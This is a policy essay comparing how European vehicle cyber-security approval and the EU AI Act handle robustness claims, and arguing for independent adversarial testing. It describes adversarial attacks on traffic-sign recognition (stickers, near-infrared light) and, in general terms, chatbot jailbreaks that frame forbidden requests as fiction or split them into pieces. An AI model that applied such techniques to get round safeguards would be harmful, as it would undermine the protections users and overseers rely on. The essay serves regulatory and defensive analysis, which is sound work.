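# Untested robustness claims in vehicle approval and mandatory adversarial testing of frontier AI

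## Robustness claims and what makes a test count as evidence

A robustness claim is a maker's statement that a system keeps working safely when someone tries to make it fail. Carmakers make such claims about the cameras and software that help drive their vehicles, and AI companies make them about the models behind chatbots. Under European law, both industries are now expected to support these claims. This support can range from well-organized documentation to the record of a deliberate attack on the system, and some kinds should be far more persuasive than others.

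In one hypothetical file, a car maker writes that its new model's front camera resists tampering, so a sticker on a road sign will not make the car misread it. In another, an AI company writes that its chatbot resists jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The claims are similar and either could be false, but the law treats them differently. Officials can approve the car after reading the file and confirming on a vehicle that the protective measures exist, even if nobody outside the company has ever tested the camera with a doctored sign. If the AI company's model is among the most capable, the company has a legal duty to attack it, but may do most of the attacking itself. A claim is unexercised if nobody independent of the maker has tried to break it, and both files may well contain such a claim.

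### Approved cars, altered signs and jailbroken models

Cars reach the European market through type approval. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), this is the procedure by which an approval authority, a public body in a member state, certifies that a type of vehicle meets the rules. The certificate covers the type, and the maker then certifies that each car it builds conforms to it. For tests and inspections the authority can designate a technical service, which is a laboratory or assessment body that works for it. A design flaw that gets past the authority once can therefore go out with every car of the type. (In the United States makers certify their own cars, and NHTSA (2016), the federal road safety agency, issues no type approvals.)

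The camera in the invented file feeds a perception system, the software that turns images into a list of signs, lanes and people. In an adversarial attack on perception, someone alters what the camera sees so that the software reaches the wrong answer but a human observer notices nothing important. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024), a study led from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the standard example of a stop sign manipulated so that a recognition algorithm reads it as a yield sign. The manipulation can be graffiti designed against the particular classifier, or subtle changes to the image or to the sign's shape. Other attacks target whether the car detects a sign at all, and *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes hiding attacks, which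 make a real sign undetectable, from appearing attacks, which make the car detect a sign where there is none.

In the experiments of *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving. Researchers have continued to find new methods. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) attacked sign recognition with near-infrared light, which people cannot see and which an attacker could trigger remotely. They report high success rates against 12 models at distances of up to 20 metres. Tests using only stickers would not have shown a manufacturer whether its system could withstand this attack.

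A jailbreak is the equivalent attack on a chatbot. The company has trained its model to refuse certain requests, or has put a filter in front of it, and the attacker looks for a wording that gets through, such as a forbidden request presented as fiction or split into harmless-looking pieces. In both cases the attacker can leave the product untouched and change only its input. A list of protective measures is weak evidence of robustness partly because it describes only the product, and the attacker may use an input that the list's author never imagined.

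The EU's AI Act requires makers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" to test it. According to the definitions printed with *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a general-purpose model displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A systemic risk is one specific to the most powerful capabilities, with a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach or its possible effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Such a risk can't be observed directly in a model, so the law uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy. Under *Article 51*, in the AI Act Service Desk's edition, a model is presumed to belong in this category if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The European Commission can also place a model in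 the category by its own decision.

### Reading the file, finding the measure, attacking the product

Someone who wants to check either claim can do three quite different things. A document check means reading the maker's evidence to see that it is complete and coherent. An implementation check means confirming that a documented measure is present in the product. An effectiveness test means attacking the product to see whether the measure holds. Applied to the two invented files, they look like this:

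| Check | On the car's camera | On the chatbot | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document check | Read the risk assessment, the list of measures and the maker's test report | Read the description of the safeguards and the company's own attack results | The measures may be missing from the product, or useless |
| Implementation check | Confirm that the car really does compare the signs it reads with a stored map | Confirm that the promised input filter is active | The measure may be present and still fail under attack |
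| Effectiveness test | Drive the car past altered signs | Try to jailbreak the model | An attack that the testers did not try may work |

The step from the second row to the third is the easiest to skip, because people naturally assume that a defence works if it exists. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that many proposed defences against altered inputs give a false sense of security, because they stop specific attacks but leave the general weakness in place. They therefore propose an audit in which the auditor first examines the model's design, then tests its robustness within the whole system, and finally tests whether the defences are sound.

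The maker, an outsider hired by the maker, or a regulator can do any of these checks, and laws often divide them among these parties. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the international rules on vehicle cyber security, the authority reads the documents and confirms on a vehicle that the measures exist, while the maker must test whether they work.

A product's maker knows it best and can attack it with the least effort, but the maker also wants to sell the product and chooses which attacks to run. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that AI companies decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that no rule compels them to disclose these as decisions. A hired outsider brings a new perspective, but the contract may determine how long the work lasts, how much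 of the system the outsider sees and who reads the result. Fernández Llorca and colleagues want auditors to have "white-box" access, meaning knowledge of the model's internals, so that they can stand in for the worst-case attacker. They conclude that the auditor must be a trustworthy, independent third party working in confidence, because makers guard those internals.

A regulator has no sales to protect, though it needs skilled people and the same access. It can also test without issuing approvals. NHTSA has run a compliance testing programme since 1968 in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Martino Lena notes that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents about the largest AI models and run its own evaluations of them.

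### How far a pass should move a belief

Checks this different need a common measure. A suitable one compares how often robust systems pass with how often weak ones do:

evidential value of a pass = P(pass if robust) ÷ P(pass if not robust)

A check's likelihood ratio is the probability that a robust system passes it divided by the probability that a weak system does. A ratio of 1 means that a pass carries no information, since weak systems pass as often as robust ones. Multiplying the odds that the system is robust before the check by this ratio gives the odds after a pass.

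Suppose, purely for illustration, that 500 of 1,000 products are robust and the other 500 are weak, so a buyer who picks one at random should think it 50% likely to be robust. In a paper check, 99% of the robust products and 90% of the weak ones pass, because a competent compliance department can write a good file about either. Since 495 robust and 450 weak products pass, learning that a product passed should raise the buyer's estimate from 50% to about 52%. In an attack test, 95% of the robust products pass, with the rest failing because of bad luck or a faulty set-up, but only 20% of the weak products pass. Since 475 robust and 100 weak products pass this test, a pass should raise the estimate from 50% to about 83%.

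| Illustrative check | Robust systems that pass | Weak systems that pass | Ratio for a pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper check | 99% | 90% | 1.1 | about 52% | about 9% |
| Attack test | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | about 83% | about 6% |

The last column shows that failing the paper check is nearly as strong evidence that a product is not robust as failing the attack test, because makers of robust products can almost always produce a coherent file. But only 55 of the 1,000 products fail the paper check, and the other 945 receive a certificate that gives the buyer almost no information about robustness.

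The ratio depends almost entirely on its denominator, the share of weak systems that pass. If 90% of them pass, the ratio cannot exceed 1.11, even if every robust system passes too. It would take seventeen independent paper checks to outdo the single attack test, and a second official reading the same file is not an independent check.

An attack test can be just as uninformative. If the testers use only old attacks that makers have learned to block, perhaps 85% of weak systems will pass, and the ratio falls back to about 1.1. Adaptive attacks are therefore important, because the attacker designs and revises them against the particular defence being tested. Fernández Llorca and colleagues caution that even attackers with full knowledge of a model's internals can produce false reassurance if they do not tailor the attack to that model. Hardly anyone knows the two probabilities for a real approval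 scheme, but the ratio is still useful for ranking checks, because it is often clear enough which of two checks a weak product would pass more easily.

The underlying idea comes from the philosophy of science. Karl Popper wrote in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), in a passage that Today in Science History reproduces, that every genuine test of a theory is an attempt to refute it. He called demanding tests of this kind severe. The philosopher Deborah Mayo has built an account of statistics on the same idea. Mayo holds in *Severe Testing* (2019) that a conjecture has not passed a severe test if little or nothing was done that would have refuted it.

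Researchers disagree about whether a likelihood ratio can express severity. In *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) think it can, provided the test is assessed before its result is known. They measure a test's worth by how far from 1 the ratio will be on average, in either direction (formally, the expected absolute logarithm of the ratio). For the illustrative checks above, starting from even odds, this measure is about 0.22 for the paper check and 2.07 for the attack test, a nearly tenfold difference.

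Mayo (2026) disagrees, arguing in a journal article also called *Severe Testing* that a likelihood ratio can indicate strong evidence for a claim even when hardly anyone has tried to find its flaws. One reason is selective reporting. Suppose a maker runs the illustrative attack test five times and files only the best result. If the runs are independent, a weak system has a 67% chance of producing at least one pass, and the true ratio drops from 4.75 to about 1.5. A reader who sees only a single pass and applies 4.75 to it will overestimate the evidence. The ratio is safe to use only if its two probabilities describe the whole procedure, including the choice of what to report.

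Mayo's other reason concerns the alternative hypothesis. Seeing one white swan is overwhelming evidence for "90% of swans are white" if the only rival is "all swans are black", but it hardly tests the 90% figure. Likewise, a sticker test may separate a robust camera very well from one that any sticker fools, without checking whether the camera resists stickers but fails under infrared light. "Not robust" in the denominator must cover every weakness that the claim rules out. A claim that a camera resists stickers can therefore be tested fairly quickly, while a claim that it "resists tampering", with no limit stated, is far harder to test.

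### What the paperwork is good for

The file is still useful because it assigns responsibility, which an attack test cannot do. The Code of Practice is a voluntary EU code that AI companies may follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies that follow it must define and allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also describe the allocation in their safety frameworks. This makes it possible to find out who was responsible for a safeguard when it fails. Car makers must likewise sign a declaration that they have cyber security processes in place and will maintain them.

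Testers can also use the maker's documents to decide where to look. They cannot try everything, and a risk assessment lists the places where the people who know the product best expect trouble. Under UN Regulation No. 155, the authority concentrates its sampling on the risks that the assessment rates as high, but can sample others too. The list saves testers time, as it would an attacker, but both would do well to look also for risks the maker left out.

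## How UN Regulation 155 approves a car's cyber security

A new car model needs cyber security approval before it can go on sale in the European Union. UN Regulation No. 155, which countries negotiated at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the rules for this approval. It applies to almost any road vehicle with an electronic control unit, a small computer that runs functions such as braking or steering. The EU made the regulation mandatory for new vehicle types in July 2022 and for all newly registered vehicles in July 2024 (Flix, Luján and Elpuente, *Cyber Security regulation*, 2022).

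The three work at IDIADA, a Spanish company that acts as a technical service, and they stress how unusual this regulation is. Most vehicle regulations prescribe a test and a minimum result, so an inspector can measure the car and compare its result with that minimum. Regulation No. 155 doesn't specify which attacks to test a car against or what result it must achieve. The authority first approves the manufacturer's way of working, and then how the manufacturer has applied it to one type of vehicle.

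### From the certificate to the yearly report

The maker first applies for a certificate for its cyber security management system, the processes and responsibilities it uses to find and treat risks. UNECE requires these processes to cover risk assessment, testing, and monitoring for attacks, from development until the last vehicle of the type leaves the road. The certificate lasts at most three years. The authority may recheck the system at any time, and must withdraw the certificate if the maker no longer meets the requirements.

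A maker normally needs a valid certificate to get a vehicle type approved. There is an exception for types of car, van and lorry approved before July 2024. If the maker could show that it had been impossible to develop the type under a certified system, it only had to show that it had adequately considered cyber security during development. The exception also covers later extensions of the same approval, so an older design can stay in production on these easier terms.

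For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must then identify the critical elements and carry out what the regulation calls an exhaustive risk assessment. The assessment must cover the individual elements and their interactions with each other and with systems outside the vehicle. The manufacturer must protect the vehicle against the risks it identifies with proportionate measures, and must test before approval whether those measures work.

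The results go into a documentation package with two parts. The first, which the maker gives to the authority or its technical service, describes the vehicle's systems, the risks, the measures against them, and the maker's tests and their outcomes. The second holds additional material, which the maker may keep on its own premises and open for inspection during the approval. Both parts must remain available for at least ten years after production ends. If the authority has not received enough information to assess the vehicle, it must refuse approval.

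After approval, the maker reports to the authority at least once a year on what its monitoring has found, including new attacks, and confirms that its protective measures are still effective. The authority must verify this information and can order the maker to fix a measure that has stopped working. In Italy, the approval authority also audits the management system at least every twelve months, under the national procedure set out in the infrastructure ministry's *Methods and criteria* (2022).

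These continuing duties are a strength. If researchers publish a new attack two years after an approval, the maker must check, under its own certified processes, whether its defences still hold, and respond within a reasonable time if they don't. But the maker writes the yearly report, and its monitoring depends partly on data and logs from vehicles. This monitoring works best for attacks that leave traces of an intrusion. A car that misreads an altered sign might record only an ordinary reading of a different sign.

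### Which tests the authority must run

Paragraph 5.1.1 of the regulation requires the authority to verify "by means of document checks" that the maker has, among other things, managed the risks from its suppliers, recorded its risk assessment and test results, and designed appropriate protection into the vehicle.

Paragraph 5.1.2 then requires the authority to test a real vehicle to verify that the maker "has implemented the cyber security measures they have documented". The authority or its technical service runs these tests, alone or together with the maker, on a sample of the measures.

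Paragraph 7.3.6 requires the maker to carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing to verify the effectiveness of the security measures implemented". The authority must refuse approval if the maker has not done so, so it has to assess the maker's tests, which it can do from the maker's reports.

In the earlier example of a car that compares the signs it reads with a stored map, an inspector can satisfy paragraph 5.1.2 by confirming that the comparison runs. Checking whether it catches a doctored sign is left to the maker's own tests under paragraph 7.3.6. No clause requires anyone independent of the maker to attack the car and see whether the protection holds.

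*A Global Survey of Standardization and Industry Practices of Automotive Cybersecurity* (Roberts, Marksteiner et al., 2023) gives a different interpretation, in which the authority must itself test whether security measures are effective. Paragraph 5.1.2 doesn't go that far, although for many measures the difference is small. The natural way to check that a diagnostic port demands a password is to try to get in without one, which also gives some evidence of whether the protection works. Software that interprets images is different, because an altered sign can get past a safeguard that is running exactly as documented.

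### Annex 5 and the altered sign

The authority's sample depends on the maker's documentation, which starts from a list of threats in Annex 5. Part A describes threats and attack methods, and Parts B and C pair them with protective measures. Most entries concern computers and networks, such as break-ins at the maker's servers, forged messages, corrupted software updates and infected USB sticks.

Two entries come close to describing an attack on a car's perception. Entry 16.3 is "interference with short range wireless systems or sensors", and its listed measure is to apply security controls to systems that have remote access. Entry 32.1 covers physical manipulation, including manipulation of the information a sensor collects. Its example is a magnet used to tamper with a sensor connected to the gearbox, and its listed measure is to prevent and detect unauthorised access.

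Neither measure would do much to stop an attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign. The attacker never touches the car or connects to it, and the camera records the scene correctly. The software then misinterprets a picture it was meant to receive. The annex does not name altered signs or images crafted to fool a neural network, the kind of learned software that recognises objects in camera images.

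Other entries are partly relevant. One of the listed threats to communication channels is "accepting information from an unreliable or untrusted source", which would describe a doctored sign if signs counted as a communication channel. But the paired measure is to verify that messages are authentic, and a car can't do that with a painted sign, which has no digital signature. The entries on falsified vehicle data, such as mileage, are more useful because they come with the suggestion that correlating data from different sources could mitigate attacks on sensors. For example, a car could compare its camera data with a map.

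A maker that follows only the list could therefore miss altered signs. Paragraph 7.3.3 is meant to prevent such omissions by requiring the assessment to consider the listed threats "as well as any other relevant risk". The regulation's definitions are broad enough for this clause to cover altered signs. A threat is a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, an organisation or a person, and a vulnerability is a weakness that a threat can exploit. Sign-recognition software that a sticker can fool seems to have such a weakness. A reluctant maker could argue that altered signs still fall outside the regulation, because it defines cyber security as protection from threats "to electrical or electronic components" and the sticker interferes only with the sign. This reading is strained, since the harm comes about through the car's electronics, but the text doesn't expressly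 rule it out.

The Italian ministry's procedure supports the broader view. Drawing on UN guidance, it says critical elements may be those that contribute to vehicle safety, and the maker should be able to justify why it has classed an element as critical or not. By that criterion, it would be hard to class a camera that helps steer or brake the car as non-critical.

Much still depends on whether the maker records altered signs as a risk. If it does, it must protect the vehicle against them and test the protection, and the authority may include the measure in its sample. If it doesn't, there is no documented measure to sample. The authority could still refuse approval because the assessment was not exhaustive. The regulation expressly names failure to consider the Annex 5 threats as a ground for refusal, but someone at the authority has to think of an unlisted threat and argue that it is relevant.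 Even a listed threat need not lead to any protection, because the Italian procedure accepts that an assessment may rate it "not relevant" or negligible.

Countries can add to the annex, and in 2026 the United Kingdom proposed adding a different kind of risk. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the UK argued that the regulation makes carmakers manage risks from their suppliers but not from the companies that will operate automated vehicles. A compromised operator could send such a vehicle unauthorised requests. The other proposals the site summarises from March to May 2026 deal with matters such as converted vehicles and separate approvals for components, and none of the summaries mentions altered signs.

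New entries can also meet resistance because carmakers worry that a listed measure will dictate their designs. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) records that SAE International, an engineering standards body, raised such a concern in January 2023 about the entries on forged messages. An entry on altered signs might avoid this problem if it specified the threat but let carmakers choose the defence.

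### How a maker rates an attack

A maker's rating of each listed risk affects how closely the authority examines it, because the authority concentrates on high ratings when it samples. The usual guide to rating risks is ISO/SAE 21434, an international engineering standard for cyber security in road vehicles. Makers need not follow it, but the regulation's requirements map closely onto it, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* (2026), a guide from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority.

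The standard combines the harm an attack could do with its feasibility, meaning how easy it would be to carry out. One method for rating feasibility adds up points for five things an attacker needs: time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment. A low total means high feasibility.

In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026), Mairaj ud din and Ahmed show how sensitive the result is to assumptions. They simulated a car with a lane-keeping system and fed false data about its position in the lane into its internal network. The car ended up 1.25 metres from its intended path, more than the 0.9 metres from the centre of the lane to its edge. They then scored two versions of the attack, one in which the attacker had confidential design data and one in which the attacker had only recordings of the car's normal network traffic.

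| What the attacker needs | Points with design data | Points with recordings only |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | 7 | 0 |
| Opportunity | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 8 |
| Feasibility | Low | High |
| Risk, where 5 is the maximum | 3 | 5 |

The two versions pushed the car almost equally far off course, so their risk values of 3 and 5 differ only because of what the attacker needs. A maker that knew only of the first version would have given the attack a 3, because it would have assumed the attacker needed the design data. That assumption accounts for 7 points of the 13-point difference between the totals.

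That attack targeted a car's internal network, but the same question arises with altered signs. A maker may assume that an attacker needs the details of the car's neural network, or that an attacker can develop the altered sign on another model and find that it works on the car too. On the scale above, that choice alone could change the total by seven points. A maker could assume in good faith that the attacker needs those details and end up with a lower rating, which would make the authority less likely to pick the measure for its sample.

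Mairaj ud din and Ahmed also criticise the method for ignoring whether an attack is detected. It also gave the maximum risk value of 5 to four cruder attacks, although at least one of the simulated car's monitoring systems raised the alarm during most of each attack. They propose using the share of an attack that the monitors miss as a multiplier in the risk calculation. This would lower the risk value of the cruder attacks, but makers would have to run the attacks and measure the response, which the ordinary scoring does not require.

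### What authorities do in practice

The regulation leaves the authorities much discretion, so the UN's vehicle forum publishes an interpretation document to make their practice more consistent. The document explains the purpose of each requirement and suggests evidence a maker could offer. The forum adopted an updated version in June 2022, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022), and amended it a year later after workshops among the approval authorities.

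The Italian procedure interprets each requirement with reference to this document. Under the procedure, the technical service "may perform security tests to confirm the results" of the maker's effectiveness tests. The maker can support its results by explaining what it tested and why, which method it used, who did the work and what counted as a pass. The testers may be the maker's own staff, a supplier or an outside organisation, so an independent attack is one of several acceptable forms of evidence.

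The procedure is stricter about how a maker approaches testing. A maker's testing process should fail the audit if the maker takes vendors' claims at face value or assumes that a product is secure because nobody has reported a problem. To pass, the maker must be able to justify its confidence to a third party, and a third party must be able to verify it. These are sensible standards for judging a robustness claim, but they apply to the maker's processes in general and don't require anyone to carry out the verification for a particular camera.

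Italy does look at effectiveness when it approves a vehicle type. The technical service studies the risk analysis and the tests that the maker or an accredited laboratory has already run, then chooses some of those tests to repeat on a vehicle under its supervision. The stated aim is to check that the maker's measures are effective, which goes beyond the wording of paragraph 5.1.2. Outside experts normally assist.

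Repeating a maker's test under supervision can expose a result that the maker invented or got by luck. In the earlier example of a maker that files only its best run, one supervised repeat would again have the full likelihood ratio of 4.75, provided that the runs are independent and the repeat is counted whatever its result. But repeating the maker's tests, however many times, won't reveal a weakness that they never covered.

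The Italian procedure also limits the eight steps of a vehicle type approval to 17 days, including at most two for repeating tests. The team can be as small as two people. Its cyber security expert needs five years' experience in a technical service and a specialised course of at least 40 hours. This time and staffing may be enough to confirm selected results, but hardly enough to develop a new attack on an unfamiliar perception system.

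The technical service also scores the vehicle type 2, 1 or 0 on each of eight requirements. To pass, the type needs an average of at least 1.7, no zeros, and satisfactory results in the repeated tests. If all eight requirements are scored, a type can pass with a 1 on up to two of them, and the maker's effectiveness testing could be one of those.

Other authorities seem to differ in how much they rely on auditing and how much on testing. In Germany, according to Roberts and colleagues, the federal motor authority's rules provide for document review, functional security tests and penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system. A technical service takes part in the tests, and the authority or a body it has authorised witnesses them. The British Vehicle Certification Agency describes the regulation as "audit based" and mentions management system submissions and staff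 interviews. Its overview does not mention attack tests, though a short public guide might leave them out. Flix and colleagues at IDIADA write that the technical service can witness some of the tests that the maker proposes, or perform them itself. They think engineers doing this work should have more experience of auditing than of testing.

So penetration tests take place at makers and suppliers during development and, in at least some countries, as part of the approval. Roberts and colleagues found that the industry mainly targets electronic control units and borrows many of its methods from ordinary office IT, although connected and automated driving technology was attracting increasing attention. Tests that fool cameras, radar and laser sensors appeared mainly in their review of academic work, which includes the sign experiments on production cars. Their survey dates from 2023, and practice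 may have changed since.

Some authority may well have driven a car past altered signs during an approval, but outsiders can't easily find out. Each authority must upload its assessment methods to a secure UN database called DETA at least 14 days before it first grants an approval under them. Other authorities then have 14 days to comment. After each approval, the authority also uploads the certificate and supporting documents. This gives authorities a way to challenge one another's standards, but the regulation doesn't require any of them to publish the material. Italy has published its methods, but they don't show which tests its technical services chose for a given car.

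The split between the two stages adds to the difficulty, because one authority can certify a maker's management system while another approves its vehicles. In May 2026 France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom proposed that the same authority should do both, so that it could assess the maker as a whole. A British paper submitted a month earlier had warned of "huge consequences" for makers that use several authorities, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The change would help the officials who sample a car's protective measures understand the process that produced them better, but it would not require them to attack the car.

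### Approving the process or prescribing the tests

The main argument for approving a process is that attackers keep inventing new methods, such as the infrared attack on sign recognition. Flix and colleagues ask how anyone could define a specific cyber security test when people discover new threats and vulnerabilities every day. Roberts and colleagues add that vehicles are too complex, and makers' methods too varied, for one standard procedure to cover the whole system throughout its life.

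China nevertheless prescribes tests. It isn't party to the UN agreement under which Regulation No. 155 operates, and its own mandatory standard, GB 44495-2024, combines requirements for the maker's management system with test methods for the whole vehicle. The technical requirements fall under external connections, communications, software updates and data, and none of these headings is about interpreting camera images.

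Older Chinese standards for individual components suggest what such tests involve. Roberts and colleagues list checks for exposed debugging ports, for software that verifies its own integrity at startup, and for communication links that authenticate the other party. These tests can show clearly whether a particular port or link meets the requirement, and an inspector can run them without relying on the maker's list of risks. However, the Chinese approach leaves much the same gap as the UN one for altered signs, because prescribed tests help only with attacks that the standard's writers anticipated.

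The argument from new attacks is a good reason not to rely on a fixed list of tests, but a much weaker reason for leaving effectiveness to the maker. A regulation can specify who attacks the car, how long they have and how much they may know about it, and let them choose the method, so the rule doesn't go out of date when someone discovers a new attack. The United States road safety agency goes some way towards this in its voluntary guidance, which Roberts and colleagues summarise. The agency recommends penetration testing during development, with testers who include qualified people who did not help develop the product.

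A serious objection to such open-ended tests is that their results depend on the testers. A skilled team may break a camera that a weaker team would have passed. Type approval relies on countries accepting one another's certificates, and conventional vehicle tests use controlled conditions so that the results are repeatable. A maker that failed could reasonably complain that a competitor had faced an easier team.

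A small set of known attacks, updated regularly, could provide the repeatable part. Passing would mean little, because makers could prepare for the attacks, but failing against a published attack would show a weakness in the camera. An independent team could then spend a fixed number of days looking for new attacks. Its findings would depend on its skill, which the authority could partly address by setting minimum qualifications and requiring a full record of what the team tried. This would take longer than the two days that Italy allows for repeating tests, and authorities would need to hire or train people who can do the work.

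How much an authority loses without such tests depends on the technology. In cryptography, a sound process is fairly good evidence of a sound product, because engineers can adopt methods that specialists have spent years trying to break. Regulation No. 155 makes use of this by requiring makers to follow consensus standards for cryptographic modules or justify the exception. Neural networks that interpret images have no comparable set of trusted defences. A maker with excellent processes may still build a camera that an altered sign can fool, so a certificate for those processes gives less assurance about the camera than about the car's encryption.

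## How self-driving systems are approved

Before an EU authority can approve a self-driving vehicle, someone has to test how it drives. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for vehicles that drive without human supervision within a predefined area, along a fixed route or in a car park. It does not cover cars whose cameras only assist a human driver.

EU law has so far limited each type of fully automated vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added technical requirements for automated valet parking, as a step towards allowing unlimited numbers of cars with this feature.

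### Track, road and fault tests

The maker first defines the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to drive, such as certain roads, weather and times of day. The assessment then uses three kinds of traffic scenario within that domain. Nominal scenarios are ordinary situations, such as a car ahead slowing down. Critical scenarios are rare or difficult situations, such as low sun glaring into a camera. Failure scenarios involve a broken component.

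On the track, the vehicle must keep its lane for at least five minutes, stop for a dummy pedestrian, and avoid objects such as a dustbin or a fallen bicycle. It must not brake hard for something it could safely drive over, such as a manhole lid. Without this last test, a system could pass the others by stopping for everything.

Road tests cover junctions, roadworks and instructions from police officers. The vehicle must also adapt its speed to different speed limit signs during these tests. To test how the system responds to faults, testers feed a single unit signals that imitate an internal failure. If the system can no longer drive safely, it must stop the vehicle in the safest possible place.

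Some pass criteria are exact. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at 5 km/h or less. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.

For a vehicle that cuts in ahead, the limit comes from the physics of braking. The automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than:

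closing speed ÷ (2 × braking rate) + reaction time + half the time needed to reach full braking

The regulation assumes that a vehicle with belted passengers brakes at 6 m/s², reacts in 0.1 seconds and takes 0.3 seconds to reach full braking. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, the limit is therefore 1.39 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds. If passengers may be standing, the vehicle has to brake more gently, so the limit rises to 3.63 seconds.

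A vehicle that detects pedestrians poorly would probably fail the pedestrian test, so a pass is good evidence that the vehicle detects them well. Makers and inspectors also know the limit in advance. Physics sets no similar limit for how much alteration of a road sign a camera should tolerate, so an attack test is harder to write into a regulation.

### Who carries out the tests

The regulation requires the authority to "conduct" or "witness" at least the listed tests that are relevant to the vehicle. Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues (2025) take a looser view in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They expect the maker to carry out most of the tests while the authority mainly verifies the evidence. The authority agrees the test parameters with the maker, then selects some tests to witness or conduct. It must conduct some physical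 tests, but can decide how many.

This guidance is voluntary, and the regulation takes precedence wherever the two conflict. Under the regulation's wording, an authority would attend every relevant test on the list, but the guidance allows it to attend only a selection.

Watching a test is better than reading a report of it, because the maker can't file only its best run. But makers know the listed scenarios in advance and can prepare for them. The regulation partly addresses this by having the authority vary conditions such as the vehicle's speed, the type of obstacle and the curve of the lane.

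The maker must also support the broader claim that the system adds no risk compared with human driving, and no set of approval tests could confirm this. The regulation gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an example of an acceptable level of risk. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) explains that this figure isn't binding and that the maker defines its own criterion.

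It would take about 30 million hours of driving without a death to be 95% confident that a self-driving system causes fewer than one death per 10 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles driving day and night would need more than three years. Makers therefore have to rely partly on simulation and argument. A good accident record would also be weak evidence that a system can withstand attacks, because an attacker can deliberately create a situation that almost never arises in ordinary traffic.

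### How the driving rules pass attacks to the cyber rules

None of the listed tests involves anyone trying to fool the vehicle. The European Commission's regulation requires "adequate robustness" of the perception system, but only against malfunctions in sensor data and adverse environmental conditions. An altered road sign seen by a working camera in clear weather hardly fits either description.

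For deliberate attacks, the regulation refers to UN Regulation No. 155. Suppose a company wants approval for a driverless shuttle that reads speed limit signs, and a sticker could make it read 30 as 80. The rules would deal with this risk as follows:

1. The driving rules require protection from "unauthorised access" in accordance with Regulation No. 155. Someone who puts a sticker on a sign never gains access to the shuttle.
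2. The maker's safety analysis must cover cyber security threats to the driving system, but the driving rules leave this to the analysis the maker does under Regulation No. 155.
3. Since the threat list in Annex 5 doesn't name altered signs, that analysis covers them only if the maker adds them.
4. The authority approving the driving system then assesses the maker's safety argument through "spot checks". These establish whether the argument is understandable, logical and implemented in the system. The authority also checks that the maker's validation plans are robust enough and that the maker has completed them.
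5. The model form for the assessment report includes a check that the cyber security certificate covers the driving system.

No one independent of the maker ever has to show the shuttle an altered sign. The officials who assess its driving can reasonably assume that the cyber security approval covered attacks. The officials who granted that approval may have seen no mention of altered signs in the maker's risk assessment, and may have assumed that the driving tests would cover misread signs.

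The Commission foresaw some overlap between safety and cyber security. Assessors must be able to link the two, and makers must ensure that their safety and cyber security departments communicate. A capable assessor might well notice the omission. However, the March 2026 amendment left the referral in place. Apart from adding requirements for valet parking, it only updated one diagram in the assessment rules and revised a clause about suppliers and other partner organisations.

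### Whether an authority could test an altered sign anyway

The annex on assessment first gives the authority a general power to test any of the regulation's performance requirements. Among other things, the system must detect and respond appropriately to relevant objects, including traffic signs, and must obey traffic rules. An authority could therefore put a speed limit sign altered with a sticker beside a test track and see whether the shuttle obeyed the real limit, without having to classify the sticker as a cyber attack.

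The authority must also check some scenarios that are critical for perception, and the regulation's examples include an "object difficult to detect". An altered sign could reasonably count as one. The maker might object that altered signs lie outside the operational design domain, but that would be awkward to argue for a shuttle that runs on public streets, where anyone can reach the signs. The maker might also object that altered signs aren't "reasonably foreseeable", which is the regulation's standard for critical scenarios. That objection is weak because researchers have published attacks on sign recognition for years.

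The clause on tampering is less useful. It requires the maker's analysis to cover "intentional tampering of the ADS" (automated driving system). The regulation defines the ADS as the hardware and software that do the driving, so a road sign isn't part of it. Its list of events that makers must report also equates tampering with unauthorised modifications. The clause would therefore cover moving the shuttle's camera, but probably not altering what the camera sees.

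A more promising neighbouring clause requires the analysis to cover situations in which the system creates unreasonable risks through "wrong comprehension of the vehicle environment". A misread sign fits this description whether the cause is dirt or an attacker. But a maker could satisfy the clause by testing only worn and dirty signs, which are much easier to handle than stickers designed to mislead its particular software.

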